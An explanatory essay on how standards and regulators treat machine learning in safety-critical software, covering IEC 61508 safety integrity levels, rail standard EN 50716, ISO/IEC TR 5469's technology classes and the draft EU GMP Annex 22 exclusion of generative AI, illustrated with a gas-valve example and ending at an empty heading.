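# Excluding types of model or requiring evidence of performance: two ways to regulate safety-critical software

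## What the two kinds of rule require

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. It closes valves in chemical plants, keeps trains apart, sets the dose on an infusion pump and moves the control surfaces of an airliner. Governments and standards bodies have regulated it for decades, and they now have to decide how to treat machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from instructions a programmer wrote. They can exclude a whole class of technique from dangerous functions, however well a particular product performs, or they can allow any technique if the product's maker produces good enough evidence that it works, though most real rules combine the two approaches.

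Industries define "safety-critical" differently. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it narrowly. In *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, a safety-critical function is one whose failure when needed would be catastrophic, which usually means losing the aircraft. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, uses the term more broadly. Its examples in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) range from pacemakers, anti-lock brakes and railway signals to software that helps manage an ambulance service's emergency response.

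Makers of ordinary software often ship it with bugs and repair them when users complain, but this is unacceptable when a bug could cause an explosion. Software faults can also stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggers them. Lundteigen (2026), in the Norwegian university text *Functional Safety*, traces this worry back to the first programmable controllers. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the FDA, the US medical regulator, attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 (7.7%) to software failures. The figure is old, and is useful only as a sign that faults did get past manufacturers. Many industries therefore require evidence of safety before software is used. Without it, Lundteigen notes, authorities deny a product access to the market or order an operation to stop.

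### Grades of integrity

How much evidence a developer must provide depends on the consequences of a failure. Industrial plants usually measure this by safety integrity level (SIL), which comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. There are four levels, and SIL 4 is the strictest. For a safety function that has to act less than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is needed. For functions that act more often, the levels limit the number of dangerous failures per hour.

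| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function that may fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the accident rate is 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 per year, or one accident in 200 years.

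The target failure rate is only part of what a SIL specifies, because reliability calculations leave out some kinds of failure, and design mistakes are the hardest kind to put a rate on. Design mistakes cause nearly all software failures, since code does not wear out. A higher SIL therefore also brings stricter requirements for architecture, programming methods, tools and procedures.

Aviation has its own scale, the design assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples for level A, braking systems for level B and flight management systems for level C. The FAA wants the probability of a catastrophic failure to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. At one in a billion, a fleet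 of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have that particular failure about once in 333 years.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a simple calculation. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the target became fewer than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 possible failures that could cause such an accident. Dividing the target equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

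Nobody measures the failure rate of the software itself, and a development assurance level (DAL) is not a failure rate. The FAA's explanation is that engineers working on a complex system either cannot determine all its possible states or cannot run all the tests they would need. Instead of testing exhaustively, they use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. This work is more rigorous where the consequences of failure are worse.

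### Four rules and one gas valve

In an invented example, a plant receives gas through a pipe with a shut-off valve. A neural network reads pressure, flow, temperature and sound, and closes the valve when it detects a rupture. A neural network is a program made of many numerical weights, which are set by training on examples. The plant's risk analysis puts the shut-off function at SIL 2, with the same limit of one failure in 200 demands.

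An example of a conventional design is one Lundteigen describes, in which the software must shut down a reactor when pressure is high. The developers break that requirement down until it specifies a particular pressure sensor, the controller that runs the logic, and the valve and output channel that carry out the command. An inspector can follow the chain in either direction.

Under a **categorical exclusion**, the regulator needs to know only whether the component belongs to the excluded class and whether the function is one that the rule protects. If both are true, the component may not be used for that function, however well it has performed in tests. The draft Annex 22 to Europe's rules on medicines manufacturing would exclude generative AI from critical applications in this way. Such exclusions were applied to conventional software before they were applied to AI. ABB, which makes industrial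 controllers, forbids loops in safety programs that engineers write in one of its high-level languages, even if the loops have been thoroughly tested.

A **de facto exclusion** requires a property that a technique cannot show, without naming the technique. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must link every line of code to a specific requirement and test every requirement. If the same rule applied to the valve, the developers would need a requirement behind each weight in the network, which they do not have. Their actual specification is a set of recordings, some of ruptures and some of pipes operating normally. Even if the network closed the valve correctly in a million trials, the developers still could not trace its weights to requirements.

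With a **process-based standard**, the assessor judges how the developers specified, wrote and checked the software. The FAA describes the guidance in DO-178C as objectives for each part of the software's life, activities that meet those objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. For the valve, that would mean written safety requirements, an architecture, detailed designs, code, tests at each level and extensive documentation. The network's developers could do much of this, including documenting the hazards, the wiring, the response time and the test plan. They get stuck at detailed design and code review, because the behaviour that matters is not in any code that a reviewer can read.

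A process-based standard in effect excludes a new technique when one of its compulsory steps has no equivalent for that technique. Standards bodies can rewrite such steps, and they have done something similar before. In the 1980s many engineers opposed programmable controllers in safety systems because software was less transparent than hardwired relays, harder to verify and prone to hidden faults. Critics of neural networks now raise similar objections. Industry spent the 1990s working out how to use the controllers safely, and IEC 61508 was first published in 1998. The precedent is encouraging but not exact, because a person can at least read a controller's program.

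An **outcome rule** sets the required result and leaves the method open. For the valve, the developers would have to show no more than one failure in 200 demands, and presumably also that needless closures stay below some limit. They could use a neural network, a pressure switch or anything else. Evidence is hard to get because real ruptures happen once a year at most. The tests must therefore use simulated ruptures, and their value depends largely on how closely the simulations resemble real ones.

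Even the best-known outcome rule places some limits on design. US law requires catastrophic failures on airliners to be "extremely improbable" and does not specify the technology. But it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and the FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof of extreme improbability. If the gas plant came under a similar rule, it would need a second, independent way to shut off the gas, however well its network performed.

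### Four properties behind the word "AI"

People who object to AI in safety functions may have any of four properties in mind. The software may have *learned from data*. It may be *adaptive*, meaning that it keeps learning while in use, unlike a static or frozen model, whose parameters stay the same. Its output may be *variable*, meaning that identical inputs can give different results, unlike a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same input. It may also be *hard to inspect*. Everyday systems show that software can have some of these properties without the others.

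| Typical system | Learned from data | Adaptive | Variable output | Hard to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed setting | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat that learns a household's routine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Points-based credit score | Yes | No | No | No |
| Number-plate reader | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Spam filter that learns from corrections | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
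| Shuffle on a music player | No | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Decades-old payroll program | No | No | No | Yes |

The distinctions matter because two of the properties are fairly easy to remove. The valve's developers can freeze the network before installing it and build it so that the same readings always produce the same decision. The resulting model is static and deterministic, but it has still learned from data and is still hard to inspect, so it still fails the traceability requirement.

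Determinism also provides less assurance than it seems to. A frozen network will give the same answer to identical readings, but the next rupture will not produce identical readings, and slightly different ones may get a very different answer. The IET observes that safety arguments have traditionally rested on proving that a system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe across all its functions. For a frozen network, proving that the operation is safe is harder than proving that it is deterministic.

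An outcome rule changes which properties of a model cause the most difficulty. Opacity is tolerable if the measurements are good. Some variability is tolerable too, because a failure rate is a statistical measure and the developers can run more trials. Adaptation causes the most difficulty, because a network that has kept learning since its tests differs somewhat from the one that was tested.

### Cost, innovation and enforcement

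Scholars of regulation have studied the same choice in rules for, among other things, smokestacks and meat plants. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) contrasts performance standards, which specify an outcome and leave the means to the firm, with design standards, which specify the means. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead expect performance standards to let firms find the cheapest way to comply, though small firms may pay more because they have to work out what to do, and some would rather be told. Performance standards can also accommodate new technology, which design standards generally cannot.

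The case for performance standards weakens when regulators have to enforce them. A regulator cannot directly measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, as it can measure emissions from a smokestack, so it has to rely on predictions, often from the firm's own models. One contributor to the article's discussion feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their own models too favorably. The discussion also included the suggestion that design standards might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technology works well, which is roughly the argument for choosing the old pressure trip over the neural network.

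These predictions carry only modest weight. The article summarises a 2002 workshop of officials and academics. Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other approaches and found none. They also point out that the categories overlap, because regulators sometimes write a performance specification that only one design of machine could meet, which in effect excludes every other design.

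Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. Technology-based rules govern what a firm does, performance-based rules govern the results, and management-based rules govern how the firm plans. This third type looks much more like software standards than the other two. Under management-based rules, for example, American meat and poultry plants must identify their own contamination hazards, choose the points in production where they can control them, set a limit at each point and keep records.

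In their analysis, performance rules suit cases where the regulator can measure results cheaply, and technology rules suit industries whose firms are similar and whose methods change slowly. Where neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest. Safety-critical software seems to meet neither condition, since its worst failures are rare, its products vary enormously and its techniques keep changing. That would help to explain why process-based standards dominate the field. The same reasoning suggests that a rule excluding a type of model will be cheap to enforce but will become less suitable as techniques change.

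Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to do well on cost and innovation, because firms know their own risks best and remain free to experiment, whereas a rule that mandates one technology can remove the incentive to look for a better one. Enforcement is again the weak point, because a regulator has to judge whether a plan is good and whether the firm follows it, and a firm can write a good plan that changes nothing in practice. In a later study of environmental regulation, *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash found that such strategies can bring improvements, but thought the results unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. Whether management-based rules work better for software assurance would have to be studied separately.

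### Few outright bans

Absolute bans on AI in safety functions are rare. Most so-called bans are recommendations, limits on scope, or requirements for evidence that the technique cannot provide.

IEC 61508 is the usual example. Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, "does not permit" AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, say that it "practically" forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, but they also report its actual wording, that AI is "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The gas valve is at that threshold. The IET says only that existing standards have "deterred" the use of AI. It adds that when no suitable standard exists, a developer in Britain can argue for a system's safety from first principles, though it advises caution where the consequences could be severe.

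Sovrano and Masetti also list DO-178C among the standards that ban AI at high integrity levels. This is a fair description of the practical effect, but it overstates the legal position. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents DO-178C as one acceptable way to comply and "not the only means". EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, also allows alternatives in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), provided that they give an equivalent level of software safety and that the agency approves them for the product in question. A developer may therefore apply for approval of a neural network, but must first devise a method of assurance and then persuade the regulator that it is as good as DO-178C.

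## Industrial and rail standards that advise against AI

The belief that IEC 61508 bans AI comes mostly from one row of a 2010 table in Part 3, which covers software. The row's full wording is narrower than most people who cite it assume, but other requirements in Part 3 still make a neural network very hard to approve.

### How the technique tables work

Part 3 lists techniques for each stage of software development, from writing requirements to testing, and grades each technique at each SIL. The grades are HR (highly recommended), R (recommended), a dash (no recommendation either way) and NR (not recommended). A developer may still use an NR technique, but must explain why during safety planning and get the agreement of the assessor, who judges independently whether the system meets the standard. Leaving out an HR technique requires the same kind of justification.

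The first two rows below are programming techniques from Lundteigen's extract of the standard. The third row is AI, which is NR from SIL 2 upwards, according to Braband and Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1, according to the chipmaker Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

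| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed language (the compiler checks how the program uses each kind of data) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic checking of error-prone parts of the language | – | – | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

### What the AI row covers

People tend to leave out the words after the dash in the row's title. They appear in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical adoption of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469.

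Braband, of the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, looked up the row in Part 7 of the standard, which describes each technique. There, AI-based systems help to predict faults, correct them and supervise equipment, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. This description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s much better than neural networks, whose weights nobody derives from a specification. Under a different technique, the first edition of Part 7, IEC (2000), cites a 1980s conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

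Braband and Schäbe read the row as aimed at control systems that correct their own faults while running, because that would make them unpredictable. Part 3 gives the same NR grades to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault. A network whose normal function is to detect gas ruptures does not correct faults in the control system, so the row would not apply to the gas valve described earlier. This reading seems better, since the broader one ignores half of the row's title.

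The broad reading is still common. Analog Devices shortens the row to a rule that AI is not recommended above SIL 1, and Sovrano and Masetti report it in much the same way, most likely because engineers who searched the standard for guidance on AI found little else. The blog post even extends the reading to cars. Its author found no mention of AI in ISO 26262, the automotive functional safety standard, and concluded that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508, even though AI already appeared to be widespread in new automotive technology.

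Reading the row narrowly is not enough to get the valve's network approved. Lundteigen's view that the 2010 edition does not permit AI rests on the properties that Part 3 calls for in all safety software: a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A trained network has trouble showing any of them. These requirements would exclude trained networks in practice even if the IEC deleted the AI row.

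Braband and Schäbe try to get around the problem of predictability by treating it statistically. Assessors normally treat software as deterministic, with design errors that good methods can make negligible. A trained model would instead have a known rate of wrong answers, which would count towards the failure rate that the SIL allows. The valve's limit is 0.005 failures per demand. If the sensors and the valve itself account for 0.003, the network may miss no more than one rupture in 500.

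The proposal is sensible, but most of the work remains. Developers still have to justify the rate, and Braband and Schäbe want assessors to examine the model itself because a long enough record of failure-free service is hard to collect. In 2020, they knew of no complete published safety argument for any AI application.

### Rail: from fault correction to machine learning

European rail standards have a similar table. In EN 50128, the older standard for signalling and other control software, Table A.3 also had a row for AI used in fault correction. EN 50716, which replaced it in 2023, has a row called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". This row plainly covers neural networks used for ordinary functions as well as fault correction, whether or not IEC 61508 does. The standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but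 it does at every higher grade.

The row advising against AI carries more weight than an ordinary recommendation, because once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer that departs from the standard's advice has to make its own case that its product meets them.

CENELEC, the European body responsible for the standard, circulated a draft amendment in April 2026 and gave its members until 26 June to respond. The draft, in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, does not change the grades. It clarifies that Table A.3 covers the architecture of functions that run in service and does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer could therefore use a language model to help write signalling software, although the standard would still advise against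 putting one in the signalling system.

That distinction is reasonable, because engineers can read and test generated code before a train depends on it. Because cloud-based tools change, under the draft developers should also record the versions of any evolving model or data set behind a tool, and consider keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws it.

### The case for exclusion

The same draft contains the most careful argument for keeping machine learning out of safety functions. It argues that there is no traceable chain from the requirements to the trained software. Developers rely on training data instead, and the data probably leave out some of the situations the system will meet. Testers then have no easy way to show how much of the system's behaviour they have covered.

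The committee lists four problems it calls hard, meaning that nobody can yet be confident of solving them with existing techniques or those in development.

The training data must include enough cases that one outside the data is sufficiently unlikely to occur in service. Suppose one gas rupture in 1,000 produces an unusual pattern of readings, and the developers have recordings of 1,000 ruptures chosen at random. The chance that none of the recordings contains the pattern is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. With 5,000 recordings, it falls to 0.7%.

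The problem can be harder than this, because there may be dozens of unusual patterns, including some that nobody has thought of. Most of the recordings would also have to come from simulations, and more recordings will not help if the simulator cannot produce a pattern. The developers could not tell from the data that anything was missing.

Written specifications have gaps too. IEC (2000) describes an independent monitor meant partly to protect against faults remaining in the specification. But a reviewer can check a written specification for omissions much more easily than a million recordings.

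Developers can make the problem smaller by limiting where the system operates. Braband and Schäbe suggest formal rules about the environment, so that every installed copy works in conditions like those of its training. Developers can also define the task more narrowly. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian, a task whose cases, such as a person in a wheelchair, are hard to list in full. Some sensor standards instead define detection of a person as a certain number of pixels or measurements that return a value within a tolerance. Engineers can trace and test that requirement whatever technique they use, but someone still has to show that meeting it is enough to protect people.

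On verification, the committee objects that nobody can see or analyse the structure of trained software. Testers therefore cannot tell how much of it their tests have covered, and they cannot use static analysis (examining a program without running it) instead.

This objection applies mainly to large, opaque models and has much less force against small ones, even if they learned from data. Engineers can see every weight in a network but usually can't interpret them. They can interpret a simple model, such as a straight line fitted to data. TR 5469 allows engineers to analyse and verify the learned parameters of such a model after training, and then treat it like any other software. For small neural networks, there are tools that can prove that no input within a stated range will produce a particular wrong output. The proofs take more computation as networks grow, and someone has to define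 the wrong output mathematically, which is easy for "pressure has collapsed and the valve is open" and very hard for "there is a child on the track".

**Validation.** Developers use machine learning because it can handle cases that nobody specified in advance, but this also means they have no complete list of right answers to check it against. For example, the valve's network might have learned to recognise the sound of the test rig instead of the sound of escaping gas, in which case it would do very well in every test on that rig.

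Tests on different equipment would probably expose this mistake. Part 3 of IEC 61508 already includes probabilistic testing. According to TR 5469, this method also suits AI if developers set a target probability and specify the test set systematically, with unintended behaviour in mind. Developers can probably do most today through validation, at least at the lower SILs. At the highest SILs, the number of tests becomes impractical.

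**Adversarial inputs.** A small change to an input can make a network give a completely different answer. The committee links this to the fact that a network learns which things occur together, not which causes which. TR 5469 includes defences, such as filtering out signals that the physical equipment could not have produced, but they do not guarantee that a network will resist every such input.

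How much this matters depends on who can reach the sensors. An attacker who can alter the signals inside a fenced gas plant could fool an ordinary pressure switch too. A camera on the front of a train is much more exposed, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign beside the line. Dirt on the lens can also alter the image without an attacker.

The committee has a strong case against a large network that has to interpret an open scene at SIL 3 or 4 and a much weaker case against a small network with a few physical inputs at SIL 1, but EN 50716 covers both in a single row.

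### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469, published in January 2024, makes finer distinctions, sorting AI by how well engineers can assure it and by what job it does. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts may still take such documents as a sign of how the profession thinks things should be done.

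There are three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I AI under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. For class III, they cannot identify such methods. The usage levels run from A1 to D, and the gas plant can illustrate each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the gas plant |
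|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network closes the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A network checks the valve's motor for wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning program works out a shut-off rule, which engineers install as ordinary code |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision by the function | A model helps to design a pressure display for operators |
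| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network steadies the pressure, so the valve has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network forecasts gas demand on a separate computer |

Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, and for any class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs an additional set of requirements, chosen to suit the use. For class III at those levels, no adequate methods were known when the report was written. The report also limits levels A1 to C to AI that finishes learning before the system goes into use, so an adaptive model is possible only at level D.

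The network that closes the valve is at level A1. To find its class, the developers first split it into parts. The program libraries that do the arithmetic are class I because they are conventional code, which the developers can review in the usual way. The trained model is not class I because the usual review is not enough for it, so the developers have to work out whether extra methods could compensate.

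They do this for each of three stages: collecting the data, training the model and producing outputs. At each stage they decide which properties they need, find methods for achieving them and set criteria for acceptance. For the data, they might require recordings at every operating pressure and in both summer and winter. For training, the criterion might be no more than one missed rupture in 500 on equipment that was not in the training data. For outputs, they might require the valve to close whenever a reading falls outside the range of the training data. They then have to argue that meeting all these criteria keeps the plant's risk acceptable.

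If the argument holds, the model is class II and the project can go ahead. If the developers cannot find a convincing method for one of the properties, perhaps because they cannot show that simulated ruptures resemble real ones, the model is class III and they cannot use it for the shut-off. They could still use it at level C to steady the pressure and leave the shut-off to an ordinary pressure switch, but it would need to be class I or II for that use too.

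This is a better design than a row labelled "AI". It takes account of what the technique is used for, and a technique can move from class III to class II when someone finds a way to assure it, without a committee rewriting the table. Its weakness is that no numerical threshold separates those two classes. Developers will prefer to call their model class II, so the classification will depend heavily on how firmly the assessor challenges them.

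### Ladkin's criticism

Ladkin's more basic objection is that TR 5469 misdescribes AI systems. The wording Ladkin quotes describes a model that stores knowledge and a separate algorithm that uses it, for instance to make a prediction. The algorithm is conventional software, so engineers can often assure it with existing methods.

Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls, intended to let the pilot fly normally even after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, rather than something a conventional program queried. Its output helped move the aircraft, so a wrong command could have caused harm directly. Ladkin also complains that the report never defines "model" or "algorithm".

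Some of Ladkin's criticism no longer applies to the published text. The Bureau of Indian Standards' copy defines "AI model" and says that an AI system combines a model with its parameters, which describes a neural network well enough. The criticism about control systems is stronger. According to a note in the published report, its three-stage diagram leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are closely tied into decisions or that change the real-world situation, and a flight controller does both. The limit on learning during use also rules out a safety function that keeps adapting in flight. Ladkin therefore seems right that the report does not adequately address adaptive controllers.

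Ladkin would assess a model by its accuracy, its traceability and the precision of the questions it is used to answer. A network that picks out abnormal medical scans, for example, may be accurate even though the question is vague. For an adaptive controller, Ladkin thinks the basic requirement is accuracy on every input within its operating range. This requirement raises the committee's earlier concern about whether anyone has covered the whole range.

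### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC is now building the classes into IEC 61508. The draft scope of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that develops the ideas in TR 5469. The scope mentions class III only in a note, which allows engineers to assign a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class.

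If this wording survives, class III software will fall outside Part 1 without being forbidden. Developers would have no approved route through the standard and would have to make their case some other way. The draft of Part 3 that BSI put out for comment is less clear, because it covers classes II and III in a single fragment with no verb. It is also uncertain what will happen to the old row on AI and fault correction, which was under review when TR 5469 came out.

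Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's 2026 entry for the standard, but the entry doesn't give the result. It describes the new material on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to guidance elsewhere, so Part 1 probably won't contain detailed instructions for neural networks. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

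TS 22440 may take longer. The comment period on its third part, a collection of worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* still lists that part as a committee draft, an early stage. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will apply to developers of class II systems only in combination with requirements that are not yet final.

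## The European proposal to keep generative AI out of critical medicines manufacturing

Europe's medicines inspectors have proposed keeping generative AI, including large language models, out of every use in a medicines factory that directly affects patients, products or records. This is closer to a ban than IEC 61508's "not recommended" grade, which still lets an engineer use a technique with a good enough justification. The inspectors published the proposal for comment in July 2025 as draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP), and it was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

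Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the six-page draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. The draft, available as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, supplements Annex 11, which covers computerised systems in general. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a 2026 paper from the drug industry's international trade federation, IFPMA, says that EU annexes count as regulation, not just guidance, and that other countries may adopt this one through PIC/S.

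### Working through the scope clause

Suppose a factory fills glass vials with an injectable drug. A camera photographs each vial, and a neural network trained on labelled photographs rejects any that are cracked, because cracks could let bacteria in.

The scope clause first classifies a model by its use, which is critical if it has a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity (roughly, the reliability of the factory's records). Finding cracks is clearly critical, while forecasting when the factory will run out of cardboard boxes is not. Many other uses are hard to classify because the draft never defines "direct". For example, a language model might summarise old incident reports for the person who decides whether to release a batch. A firm that wants to use the model this way has an obvious reason to call the use non-critical.

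Annex 22 covers only models trained on data. Software written by hand stays under Annex 11, so a hand-written simulation that uses random numbers would seem to fall outside Annex 22, even though its output varies.

The model must also be static. If the vial network retrained itself every night on that day's photographs, it would be adaptive, and the factory should not use it for a critical task. The draft gives no reasons for its exclusions, but the rest of the text makes this one easy to explain. A firm has to consider a retest after any change, so it would have to consider retesting this network every morning.

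The model must also be deterministic. The case for this is less obvious, but presumably the drafters thought a test result means less if the same photograph can pass one day and fail the next.

The draft excludes generative AI and language models last, and presents this exclusion as following from what comes before it. Most language models are frozen while in use, so the objection must mainly be that their output varies. If developers built a language model whose output did not vary, that reasoning would not apply to it, but the exclusion still would, because the clause names language models.

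The clause excludes certain types of model from the annex and adds that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Without that addition, a firm could have made a case for using them under Annex 11.

| System in the vial factory | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Frozen network that rejects cracked vials | Admitted, if it passes the tests |
| The same network, retraining itself every night | Excluded as adaptive |
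| Model that predicts a batch's purity, with answers that vary between runs | Excluded as variable |
| Language model that grades how serious an incident was | Excluded by name |
| Language model that drafts slides for a staff briefing | Allowed, if a qualified person is responsible for checking the slides |

### What admitted models have to show

The draft mostly sets a performance standard for the models it permits. An expert in the process must set acceptance criteria, and someone must approve them, before testing starts. The criteria must require the model to perform at least as well as whatever it replaces.

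Suppose the factory's human inspectors reject 90% of cracked vials. The developers test the network on 500 cracked vials that weren't used to train it, and it rejects 470 of them, or 94%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%, so the network is very probably better than the inspectors. If the developers had used only 50 vials and the network had rejected 47, the rate would still be 94%, but the interval would run from about 84% to 98%, and the network might well be worse. The draft calls for "adequate statistical confidence" without giving a figure.

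A good average can also hide poor performance on some kinds of input. For example, 30 of the 500 vials might have had hairline cracks, and the network might have found only 12 of those. The draft would therefore require firms to divide the inputs into subgroups, such as by type and severity of defect, and test enough examples of each.

A separate criterion would cover good vials that the network wrongly rejects. Reducing such errors is one of the main reasons manufacturers want to use deep learning here. IFPMA complains that conventional automated inspection flags many good vials as defective, which staff then have to re-inspect by hand.

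The rules on test data are the strictest in the document. Developers must not use test data for training, because a network can score well on photographs it was trained on by memorising them. They can collect the test data after training has finished, or set it aside beforehand and control access to it. An employee who has seen the test data should not help to train the model. If a firm is too small for that, the employee may help only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. Developers should generally keep the objects separate too, so they should not train the network on one photograph of a cracked vial and test it on another photograph of the same vial.

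Reviewers also have to look at which features of the input drove the model's decisions. A heat map over the photograph, for instance, might reveal that the network was reacting to a smudge on the camera rather than to the cracks. The system should log a confidence score for each decision where possible, and the firm should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is very low.

The hardest part for firms may be comparing a model with the process it would replace. The opinion article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people a model would replace. Visual inspection is an exception. *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output* (Klimas) describes the Knapp test, in which inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly to establish how often they reject each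 one. Automated inspection has to do at least as well. Grading incidents has no equally established test, so a firm would first have to give its experts the same set of reports and see how often they were right, which seems worth doing even if the firm never buys a model.

### What determinism does and does not guarantee

The vial network meets the determinism requirement, so if a cracked vial reaches a hospital, investigators can run the stored photograph through the network again and reproduce the decision. The factory can also run the same set of photographs every month, and if any answer differs, something in the system has changed.

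None of this ensures that the answers are right. If the supplier switches to slightly greener glass, the network may start to pass cracked vials, and it will do so consistently. Its confidence score may not drop, because neural networks can give high confidence scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data. The network would then never answer "undecided".

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's article in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a real failure of this kind. A drug company used a tool that read reports of deviations (departures from the approved process) and proposed a risk grade for the quality team to approve. The tool had been trained on reports from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. It relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing from the packaging reports, so it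 graded every deviation there low or medium, including some that should have been high risk. Each grade looked plausible to the person approving it, and the company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of grades by site. Making the tool perfectly repeatable would not have prevented this. The account is one consultant's anecdote about an unnamed client, but the way the tool failed is familiar.

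Repeatability can be a disadvantage. If human inspectors each have a 70% chance of spotting a faint crack, having two check independently cuts the chance of missing it from 30% to 9%. The frozen network gives the same result each time it is shown the same photograph, so a second check doesn't help. Copies of the network on ten production lines will all miss the same cracks.

A language model can come close to meeting the requirement. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Drapeau attributes the variation in a model's answers to this sampling. Developers can turn sampling off, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but the output often still varies in practice, although in theory it should not.

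Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result, 1,004, to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves the total at 1,000. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

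A language model makes billions of such additions. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The results can therefore vary very slightly with how many people are using the service. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these differences can change which one the model outputs, and therefore the text that follows.

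Horace He and colleagues turned sampling off, asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. When the team rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. The main drawback was that the model ran more slowly. In one test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

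These results are a problem for a rule based on determinism, because a language model can satisfy it with the right software, while the vial network might not. If the factory processed photographs in batches of varying size, the same rounding effects could change the network's result for a borderline photograph from "reject" to "accept". The rewritten routines also did not improve accuracy. A repeatable language model can still produce a false statement, and it will produce the same one each time it is given the same prompt.

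### Repeatability, inspection and control over changes

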